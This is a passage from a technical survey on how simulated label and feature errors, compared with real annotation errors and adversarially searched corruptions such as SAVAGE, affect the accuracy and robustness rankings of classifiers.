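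The average loss is 1.8 points, about a third of the limit of 5.26. The liver data lost the most points, but the ranking is different in the last column, which shows that the error on the votes data grew by half.

Random flips at this rate do not change the Bayes rule, so these losses come from limited training data and AdaBoost's tendency to fit false labels. Stopping training early would reduce that overfitting, but Yan and colleagues do not report when the earlier experimenters stopped.

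### Is the limit "fairly tight"?

Yan and colleagues conclude from their simulations that the limit of ε/(1 − ε) is "fairly tight". It is tight for the worst possible contamination, because carefully placed false observations can reach it, but it poorly predicts the accuracy lost under their contamination methods. The cropland classifier's loss was less than 1% of the limit, and AdaBoost's was about a third.

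The mixture of two normal classes is an especially weak test of the limit. Because its classes are equally common, only one of the five recipes, class-restricted flipping, changes the Bayes rule at rates up to 10%. Any accuracy that a consistent method loses under the other four is a finite-sample effect that shrinks toward zero as the training set grows.

This effect can be small for a simple classifier. In a ten-feature version of the two-bell example, the class means are still 2 apart and each class has variance 1 in every direction. The classifier assigns each observation to the nearer of the two estimated class means. With 1,000 clean training observations, its error is about 0.12 points above the lowest possible error. Flipping 10% of the labels pulls the estimated means together, so the same random variation tilts the boundary further and the excess error rises to about 0.19 points.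 The loss is 0.07 points, compared with a limit of 11.1. With 100 training observations, the loss would be roughly ten times as large.

A finite-sample loss can also come close to the limit by coincidence. In the clothing experiment by Khan and Abusager, the linear support vector machine's loss with 5% of the labels flipped almost exactly matched the limit of 5.26. But its losses at 10% and 20% were only slightly larger, while the limit rises to 11.1 and 25.

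### The Guangzhou land-use study

In 2019, Yan and colleagues used label flipping to judge whether a data set's existing labels were good enough. They took 2,880 training samples and 423 test samples from a satellite image of Guangzhou, China. Each sample had 56 features and belonged to one of seven land-use types. They flipped 1% to 10% of the training labels, then trained a random forest and a logistic regression with a lasso penalty.

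The random forest's error stayed nearly flat, while logistic regression's rose notably. The results again appear only as curves, but the forest's error with all the features and the original labels was about 4.8%. With 423 test samples, one more mistake adds 0.24 percentage points, and the standard error at a 4.8% error rate is about 1 point. A nearly flat curve therefore rules out a large loss but not one of a few tenths of a point.

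Yan and colleagues reasoned that if every classifier's curve is steep, the original labels may contain many errors, and that if at least one curve is flat, the errors are either rare or harmless to that classifier. A flat curve is useful evidence about errors that resemble random flips. Steep curves are weaker evidence, because a classifier with many weights and little data can lose accuracy quickly even if every original label is correct.

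### Wrong labels and wrong features on the same data

Zhu and Wu made an early comparison of label and feature errors in 2004. They corrupted each separately, in the training data, the test data or both, and worked mainly with C4.5, a method for building decision trees. *A study of the effect of different types of noise* (Nettleton, Orriols-Puig and Fornells, 2010) describes this design and extends the comparison to four learning methods on 13 classification problems.

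They expected errors to affect nearest neighbors and support vector machines most, because both rely on individual observations. Naive Bayes, which relies on frequencies across the whole training set, was the most robust overall, and the support vector machine was the least robust. But the ranking changed with the type of error and the data set. In the study of malicious software described earlier, the support vector machine was one of the most robust methods.

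Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, corrupted labels and features in three data sets about credit, contraception and telephone customers. They trained five types of classifier and averaged the results of five runs. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of a class's predictions that are correct, and averaged this score over the classes. Mohammed, Budach and colleagues (2025) published the journal version as *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data*.

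For most of the classifiers, flipping up to 20% of the training labels lowered the F1 score by no more than 10%. On the credit and contraception data, the score fell almost linearly as more labels were flipped. On the telephone data, the linear methods' scores changed little until about half of the labels were wrong, then fell sharply. On all three data sets, every classifier did worse than guessing at random in proportion to the class sizes once the share of correct labels dropped to 1 divided by the number of classes. This threshold agrees with the tipping points for global flipping.

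Wrong features had less regular effects. On the contraception data, the classifiers' scores fell little until feature quality dropped to about 0.8, then declined more steeply. On the credit data, a small amount of feature noise lowered the multilayer perceptron's score by more than 10% but hardly affected the other classifiers.

A feature quality of 0.8 does not mean that 20% of the rows are contaminated. Budach and colleagues replaced a share of the values in every categorical column and added normally distributed noise to every value in the numeric columns. The credit data have 13 categorical columns. If 20% of the values in each are wrong, independently of the other columns, only about 5% of the rows have all 13 values right. The label test at the same nominal level leaves 80% of the rows unchanged. The results therefore don't show which kind of error does more harm per corrupted row.

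*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) gave each kind of error the same budget and found that label errors and selection bias (the omission of certain kinds of rows) damaged models more than missing values did. The tests used harmful error patterns found by a search procedure, so the results are closer to the worst case than to random contamination.

Some comparisons report which model is more accurate after corruption, but that model may still have lost more accuracy than the other. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) compares a standard tabular foundation model with a version whose layers share their weights. With 20% label noise, the standard model was more accurate on all ten data sets. But on the vehicle data set, its lead shrank from 31.2 points with clean data to 19.4 with label noise, so it lost 11.8 points more than the shared-weight version. On the balance-scale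 data set, its lead grew from 23.2 to 28.8 points with label noise, which means it lost less accuracy than the shared-weight version, but it lost more with feature noise, which cut its lead to 5.6 points.

### A fixed count or a coin toss

An experimenter can corrupt exactly 50 of 1,000 observations, or corrupt each observation with 5% probability, so that the number is 50 only on average. The second scheme matches the mixture formula. *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) compares the two schemes for methods that predict a range of values instead of a class. It shows that contamination has the same effect on its bounds under both schemes, and that fixing the count removes only the variation due to the random number of replacements.

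This variation matters most where the loss rises steeply with the rate. Suppose the two-bell training set has 500 observations in class 1, and each has a 20% chance of getting the wrong label. The number of wrong labels is typically within 9 of the expected 100, so the actual rate is usually within about 1.8 percentage points of 20%. The large-sample loss over that range is about 0.6 to 1.0 points, compared with 0.8 at exactly 20%. The variation is negligible in an average of 100 runs, but not in a single run.

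### Scaling and tuning

Yan and colleagues scaled five of their ten real data sets to the range from 0 to 1 to speed up training, but they do not state whether they did this before or after contaminating them. The order matters a lot for Cauchy replacement, because min–max scaling is very sensitive to extreme values, but it hardly matters for flipped labels or swapped features, which introduce no new values. An analyst with real data has to scale them with the errors already present, so scaling before contamination makes the test too easy.

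Tuning raises a similar problem. Yan and colleagues chose the settings of their support vector machines to match the accuracy that others had reported for the same data, which means that the settings suited the uncorrupted data. Corrupted data often call for stronger smoothing. For a nearest-neighbor classifier with five features, the theory of Cannings and colleagues implies that chance variation in the votes accounts for 44% of the excess error at the best k for clean data. Flipping 30% of the labels multiplies this part by 6.25. If k stays the same, the total excess error becomes

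0.44 × 6.25 + 0.56 = 3.3

times as large. With a new k that suits the flipped data, it grows only by a factor of 2.3. Keeping the clean settings therefore exaggerates the damage that a careful analyst would suffer.

The opposite choice is to tune each model after the corruption but on clean validation data. *Tabular Numeric Stretch Transformation* (2026) describes such a test, with random labels in the training data only. This can understate the accuracy loss, because clean validation data help to choose settings that resist the errors. For uniform flips, clean validation data may help only slightly, since tuning on flipped labels also works if the validation set is large enough. When all the errors fall in one class, tuning on corrupted validation data can favor the same biased predictions as training on corrupted data, and clean validation data would hide this problem.

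### Repetitions and the size of the test set

Khan and Abusager used one random seed, so each of their losses comes from a single random contamination of the data. This may be why their support vector machine appeared to lose less accuracy at 20% contamination than at 10% on the clothing data. If single runs typically deviate from the true average by 2 points, an average of five runs deviates by about 0.9 points and an average of 100 by 0.2.

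Budach and colleagues reduced some of the variation differently, by fixing the random selection so that the values corrupted at 20% include all those corrupted at 10%. This gives smoother curves, but an unusually harmful selection at a low rate also affects every higher rate.

Repeating the contamination does not remove the chance error from a small test set. Yan and colleagues set aside 20% of the glass data for testing, which gave them about 43 observations, each worth 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. They therefore repeated the random split as well, but three of their real data sets came with a fixed test set. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes tests with 42 to 346 items per task and warns that changing the random seed could shift results by up to about 5 points on the smaller tasks. The typical loss from 5% contamination would be too small to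 detect in tests of that size.

### Corrupting the test features as well

A classifier trained on bad records often has to deal with bad records in use too. In the two-bell example, replacing the features of 5% of the training observations costs a consistent classifier nothing. If the same happens to 5% of the test observations, it can only guess on those, and the lowest possible error rises from 15.9% to

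0.95 × 15.9% + 0.05 × 50% = 17.6%.

Better training cannot recover these 1.7 points. When Budach and colleagues trained on clean data and reduced the quality of the test features, F1 scores fell roughly linearly. At a quality of 0.5, the linear methods had lost about 10% of their F1 score.

Clean training data are not necessarily best for a classifier that will be used on noisy data. Nettleton and colleagues recount a 1986 finding by Ross Quinlan that, at high noise levels, the correct decision tree did worse on corrupted data than an imperfect tree built from similarly corrupted data. A tree trained on noisy features relies less on the unreliable ones. Cleaning only the training features can therefore lower accuracy if the records in use stay as noisy as before, although it would help on a clean test set.

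Corrupting labels in both the training and test data produces a misleading result. Budach and colleagues found that the score first fell and then rose again as they flipped more labels. With two classes and more than half of the labels flipped, a classifier learns to give the wrong answer but appears accurate because most of the test labels are wrong in the same way.

### The loss expressed in training data

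The same contamination lowers accuracy by more points on a small training set than on a large one, so losses in points are hard to compare between studies. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* converts the loss into an amount of data. It fits a curve of accuracy against the number of clean training rows, trains a model on rows with 20% wrong labels, and uses the curve to find how many clean rows would give the same accuracy.

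For two classes and random flips, the voting argument from global flipping gives a rough prediction. Near the boundary, n labels with a share ε flipped are about as informative as (1 − 2ε)²n clean labels, which is 36% of n at ε = 20% and 16% at ε = 30%.

The TabPFN results of Zhang and colleagues are more favorable. With clean labels, the model matched the Bayes rule once it had more than 2,000 training observations. With 30% of the labels flipped, it needed 5,000 to come close. This suggests that the data with flipped labels were as useful as about 40% as much clean data, rather than 16%. But the comparison is loose, because nearly matching the Bayes rule is a lower standard than matching it, and because even a lot more data barely improves a model that is already this close to the best possible error.

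## Do simulated errors predict the harm done by real ones?

Random errors usually do less harm than real ones. When human annotators mislabeled 9% of a set of photographs, a standard neural network lost 5.2 percentage points of accuracy. Random flips at the same rate, between the same classes, lowered its accuracy by only 0.8 points. On a similar set with 100 classes, the two losses were almost equal, so no fixed factor converts the loss from random flips into the loss from human errors.

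### What random errors leave out

Real errors are more common in some observations than in others. Annotators mislabel blurred photographs more often than sharp ones, and a health service that rarely tests poor patients misses more of their illnesses. Misaligned images have the wrong pixels along field edges. Most standard methods of simulating errors, however, give every observation the same chance of corruption.

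Clustered label errors can do more harm than evenly spread ones because a flexible classifier follows the majority label in each region. Suppose that two classes do not overlap and that 10% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, 90% of the labels are right everywhere, and a consistent classifier loses no accuracy. If the errors all fall in one region holding a sixth of the data, 60% of the labels there are wrong, so the classifier learns the wrong answer for that region and loses 16.7 percentage points of accuracy. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test of this kind, with up to 60% of the labels wrong in minority subgroups and none wrong elsewhere.

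Missing values cluster too. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* reports an analysis of 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns. In 91% of these columns, a model could use the rest of the row to predict whether the value was missing, with an F1 score above 0.9. Some of the gaps are probably deliberate, since questions about jobs don't apply to small children.

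The reasons to use random corruption are mostly practical. The experimenter knows the error rate, can repeat the test with fresh random draws, and can change one thing at a time. *Extending GouDa* (Restat, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) describes a data generator that inserts controlled errors into a table and also supplies the error-free version. Real datasets rarely come with an error-free version. Researchers estimate that 38% of the labels in Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing pictures, are wrong, but they verified only a subset, so nobody can train the same classifier on a fully corrected copy and measure how much the errors hurt its performance.

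Random flips are also a useful baseline. If clustered errors cost more than random ones at the same rate, their placement must be responsible.

### Human annotators and random flips compared

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared simulated label errors with real ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training photographs in each set. Three workers labeled each CIFAR-10 photograph, and one labeled each CIFAR-100 photograph.

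They then counted how often the workers mistook each class for every other class, and randomly flipped the original labels at the same rates. For example, if workers labeled a quarter of the trucks as automobiles, the simulation gave that label to a random quarter of the trucks. The two versions differed only in which images had the wrong label. The table gives the accuracy loss of the same network under standard training, averaged over five runs.

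| Labels | Share wrong | Loss, human errors | Loss, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9.0% | 5.2 points | 0.8 points |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17.2% | 7.9 points | 1.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three workers | 40.2% | 15.2 points | 6.2 points |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% | 21.2 points | 20.0 points |

The "worst of three" set uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one. This picks out the photographs that people find difficult, so the rows with 9% and 17% are better evidence about ordinary annotation. There, the human errors did four to six times as much harm as the flips.

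Wei and colleagues also found that the network memorized wrong human labels more readily than random ones. They attribute this to the fact that workers tend to mislabel pictures that are misleading or ambiguous. A truck that people take for an automobile probably shares visible features with automobiles, and a network can learn these features and repeat the mistake on new pictures.

To check that the human errors depended on the picture, they sorted the photographs of each class into five groups of similar images and compared the confusion rates across the groups. In CIFAR-10, the human errors differed significantly from random flips in nine of the ten classes. In CIFAR-100, they did so in only about half of the classes. (The test measured the same labels ten times over, so it overstates the certainty of these differences.)

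This may partly explain the small gap on CIFAR-100. The dataset also has only 500 training photographs per class, so even random flips do a lot of damage. Some of the labels counted as errors are debatable. For example, workers often chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, which counts as wrong because the official label is "flatfish".

### Do rankings of methods carry over?

A test that underestimates every loss could still show which method is the most robust. Wei and colleagues published accuracies for 18 training methods under simulated and real errors, so we can calculate a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

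| Data | Share wrong | Rank correlation between human errors and random flips |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9.0% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three workers | 40.2% | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% | 0.92 |

DivideMix and ELR+ took the top two places in all of these rankings. Both train two networks together and use other techniques such as blending training images. The order of the other methods changed a lot on CIFAR-10. In the "worst of three" comparison, plain training beat 10 of the 17 specialized methods under random flips, but only one under human errors. Someone who relied on the random flips might have concluded that most of the specialized methods didn't help.

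Chance explains some of the change in ranking, because eight methods were within half a point of each other under random flips. But chance is unlikely to explain why ELR, a simpler relative of ELR+, ranked last under random flips and sixth under human errors. All 18 methods train the same type of network, so the comparison doesn't show whether a ranking of other classifiers, such as random forests and support vector machines, would hold under human errors.

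Other comparisons found more agreement between kinds of error. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested ten methods on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. With 50% noise, methods that select trustworthy training images mostly did better than methods that change the penalty or estimate the flip rates. This was true both for uniform errors and for errors that depended on the image, though both kinds were simulated.

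In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler (2025) compared ways of finding wrong labels in images and tables, under both simulated and real errors. The approach that was best in most scenarios averages the model's predictions over the course of training, then subtracts the highest score of any other label from the given label's score. Rankings of detection methods may therefore carry over from simulated to real errors better than rankings of training methods do.

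### Where in the feature space the errors fall

In the two-bell example, flipping every label in the 10% of the data closest to the cut lowers a consistent classifier's accuracy by 1.0 percentage points, because the two classes are almost equally likely there. Flipping every label in the 10% farthest from the cut lowers it by 9.9 points, while flipping the same number of labels uniformly at random doesn't lower it.

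Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, found a similar pattern in experiments. They trained a small neural network on artificial data with two features, up to ten normally distributed classes and 100 training observations per class. Under uniform flips, the network stayed accurate almost up to the tipping point, which is 90% for ten classes. When they concentrated the flips far from the class boundaries, accuracy dropped significantly at flip rates of only 10% and 20%.

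However, they expect real errors mainly in ambiguous cases, such as blurred images or patients with contradictory test results, and such cases tend to lie near a boundary. Errors far from a boundary are more likely to come from a systematic fault, such as a form that assigns the wrong code to one kind of clear-cut case.

The large losses that Wei and colleagues measured do not necessarily contradict the idea that errors in ambiguous cases do little harm, because a picture that confuses a hurried worker may not be close to the boundary that a well-trained network would draw. The workers also tended to err in one direction, labeling trucks as automobiles more often than the reverse, so their errors did not cancel.

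Oyen and colleagues got less clear results on real photographs. They gave CIFAR-10 pictures wrong labels based on how much each picture resembled other classes, and compared this with flips that treated all pictures in a class alike. They tested four methods designed to cope with wrong labels. With 20% of the labels wrong, each method's accuracy differed by at most 2 points between the two kinds of error. With 40% wrong and two possible wrong classes, MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, reached 86.3% accuracy when the flips ignored the picture and 78.3% when they depended on it. But with only one possible wrong class, a method with a modified penalty reached 57.4% when the flips ignored the picture and 74.7% when they depended on it.

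*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) also places errors on hard cases, but it creates those cases by damaging images in controlled ways and derives the label errors from the damage. On CIFAR-10, this can produce labels that match human uncertainty more closely than those of an existing simulated benchmark. These errors also caused DivideMix and another well-known method, Co-Teaching, to fail in ways they did not when unreliable simulated annotators produced errors at comparable rates. DivideMix was one of the two best methods in every ranking above, so a method that consistently ranks well can still fail under a different pattern of errors.

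### Errors concentrated in one group

In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) built a benchmark from 15 two-class tables about health, credit, education and social benefits. The benchmark has six basic patterns of wrong labels. They tested 22 models, from logistic regression to neural networks.

| Pattern | Labels that may flip | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | A clerk's typing mistake |
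| Conditional | Those of one group | Wrong diagnoses among poor patients |
| Correlated | Those of people who belong to two groups at once | Wrong diagnoses among patients who are both old and poor |
| Concatenated | Those of people who belong to either of two groups | Misreporting by colleges with many veterans or extreme admission rates |
| Temporal | Any, at a rate that depends on the date or context | Old loan records entered by hand |
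| Class-conditional | Any, at a different rate in each class | Food stamp recipients recorded as non-recipients |

Most of the experiments compare random flips with what is called biased noise, which flips 30% of the labels within one group, mainly in one direction. The groups make up 19% to 33% of the data, so only about 7% of all labels are wrong.

Random label flips did little harm. They lowered the accuracy of CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, from 85.1% to 83.6%, averaged over flip rates of 30% and 40%. Biased noise did much more harm per wrong label. With about 7% of the labels wrong, it lowered the ROC-AUC of ResNet, a neural network, by 4.4% on average, about as much as random flips did at rates of 30% to 40%.

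As with class-restricted flipping, a consistent classifier that can identify the group predicts the mislabeled class too rarely there. Suppose the group is a quarter of the data, 30% of its positive labels become negative, and the features follow the two-bell example. Recall inside the group then falls from 84.1% to 70.6%, so the classifier misses nearly twice as many positive cases there. Recall outside the group doesn't change, and overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points.

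Jackson and colleagues found that biased noise widened the difference in recall between groups by 0.216 on average across the models. On unemployment data, accuracy stayed near 97% in all conditions, while the difference in recall reached about 0.79 for logistic regression. Very few people in this data are unemployed, so overall accuracy again reflects little of the damage.

Which pattern is worst depends on what the experimenter measures. Correlated errors barely changed overall performance, but they could triple the gap between groups when the affected group was small. Concatenated errors lowered accuracy noticeably, by about 4% across the models on the income data, where the affected groups cover 69% of the people. But they also change many more labels than the other patterns, so this drop does not show that they do more harm for a given number of errors. In a comparison at equal overall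 error rates on data about high blood pressure, CatBoost's performance declined much more steeply under biased noise than under random flips.

The benchmark also suggests that the most robust model depends on the pattern of label errors, but the evidence is mixed. Jackson and colleagues found boosted trees more consistently robust to random flips, while under biased noise FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, lost a third less ROC-AUC than XGBoost. Yet even with 30% to 40% random flips, FT-Transformer lost less ROC-AUC (1.5 points) than CatBoost (5.2 points), although FT-Transformer's average leaves out two of the data sets. The advantage of boosted trees is mostly consistency, because FT-Transformer's results depend much more on careful tuning.

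### Copying the confusions of a classifier

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, simulate labeling errors in medical images with "confusion-calibrated noise", which falls between uniform flips and real errors. They train a standard network, count how often it mistakes each class for each other class, and use these counts to choose the wrong labels. The experimenter still sets the overall error rate, but a mole is more likely to be mislabeled as a melanoma than as a lesion that looks nothing like it.

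In the formula for label flipping, a flipped label from class a becomes b with a probability proportional to e^T, where T is the entry for a and b in the network's confusion matrix. The effect depends heavily on whether T is a share or a count. If T is a share, a confusion rate of 30% gives e^0.30 = 1.35 and a rate of 1% gives e^0.01 = 1.01. The first mistake is about a third more likely than the second, instead of 30 times as likely, and the flips are almost uniform. If T is a count, 30 confusions against 10 make the first mistake about 500 million times as likely. Anyone who repeats the test has to know which version was used. Probabilities directly proportional to the confusion rates would avoid the problem.

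Even a perfect table of confusions doesn't show which images within a class are mislabeled. Wei and colleagues calibrated random flips on the confusions of human workers, a better source than a network's mistakes, but on CIFAR-10 the flips still produced only a sixth to two fifths of the loss caused by the human errors. On CIFAR-100 they came close. Confusion-calibrated noise is a reasonable improvement on uniform flips, but when errors depend on the individual image, it can underestimate the damage as badly as uniform flips do. Li and colleagues also test their method on real errors, including those in chest X-ray labels taken from written reports, using the majority vote of five radiologists as the reference.

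*Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) describes a language model trained on the errors in 12 real tabular data sets to generate similar ones. Error-detection programs scored about as well on the generated errors as on the real ones in nearly all the data sets. This is direct evidence that simulated errors can predict performance on real ones if the simulation learns from real examples. However, these results are for error detection, and a program can detect errors equally well in two tables that would harm a classifier to different degrees.

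### Searching for the worst plausible corruption

Another approach is to find out how much harm realistic errors could do. SAVAGE, the search procedure in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, searches for the error pattern that most harms a given classifier and the cleaning steps before it. The search is limited to patterns that a person can read and judge, whereas the theoretical worst case allows any replacement distribution.

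It describes errors with a dependency graph. Each column has a clean version and a corrupted version, and arrows show which clean columns influence the errors in a corrupted one. For example, an arrow from insurance status to wages can show that wages are often missing for patients who pay for themselves. A rule then states the affected range and the probability of an error, such as "if the applicant belongs to a minority and the application was rejected, the repayment record is missing with a probability of 95%". The same scheme covers wrong labels and rows that never enter the data.

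SAVAGE searches on two levels. The upper level starts with rules that depend on a single column, keeps the most harmful ones and extends them by one column at a time. For each set of columns, the lower level tunes the ranges and probabilities. For every candidate, SAVAGE corrupts the training data, runs the cleaning and training steps, and measures performance on the test data. The user can limit the share of corrupted rows and exclude implausible rules.

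In one test on census data, SAVAGE introduced missing values, an automatic tool cleaned the data, and a logistic regression predicted who earns more than $50,000. The test compared SAVAGE's corruption with the most harmful of 100 random ones.

| Corruption budget | ROC-AUC, worst of 100 random corruptions | ROC-AUC, SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.42 |

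Random guessing would score 0.5, so at 30% the model ranked people slightly worse than chance. Missing values can cause this if the chance that a value is missing depends on the label. For example, if education is missing mostly for highly educated people with high incomes, and the cleaning tool fills the gaps with the average, many high earners appear to have average education. Random gaps affect both classes equally and don't reverse the relationship between education and income.

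SAVAGE also found patterns of missing values that were more harmful than the ones experts had designed by hand. A model that predicts diabetes had an F1 score of 0.95 on complete data from 905 people in India. The hand-made patterns lowered its reported score to 0.88 with a 10% budget and 0.87 with a 30% budget. SAVAGE lowered it to 0.81 and 0.36 with the same budgets by removing values for diabetic people with at most two pregnancies and no family history of the disease. None of the hand-made patterns depended on the diagnosis.

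These scenarios show what could happen, and their realism depends on the user's judgment. SAVAGE uses the test results to choose them, as an attacker might, whereas accidental errors are made without regard to those results. In deliberate poisoning, an adversary can study the data before choosing which labels to change, as *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) assumes, so a good result under random flips does not guarantee a good result under poisoning.

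Most structured patterns do much less harm than the worst one. The researchers tried all 5,619 possible dependency graphs for missing values in one column of an employee table and tuned each to do as much harm as possible. About 87% of them lowered the ROC-AUC by less than 0.08, and only 16 lowered it by 0.24 or more.
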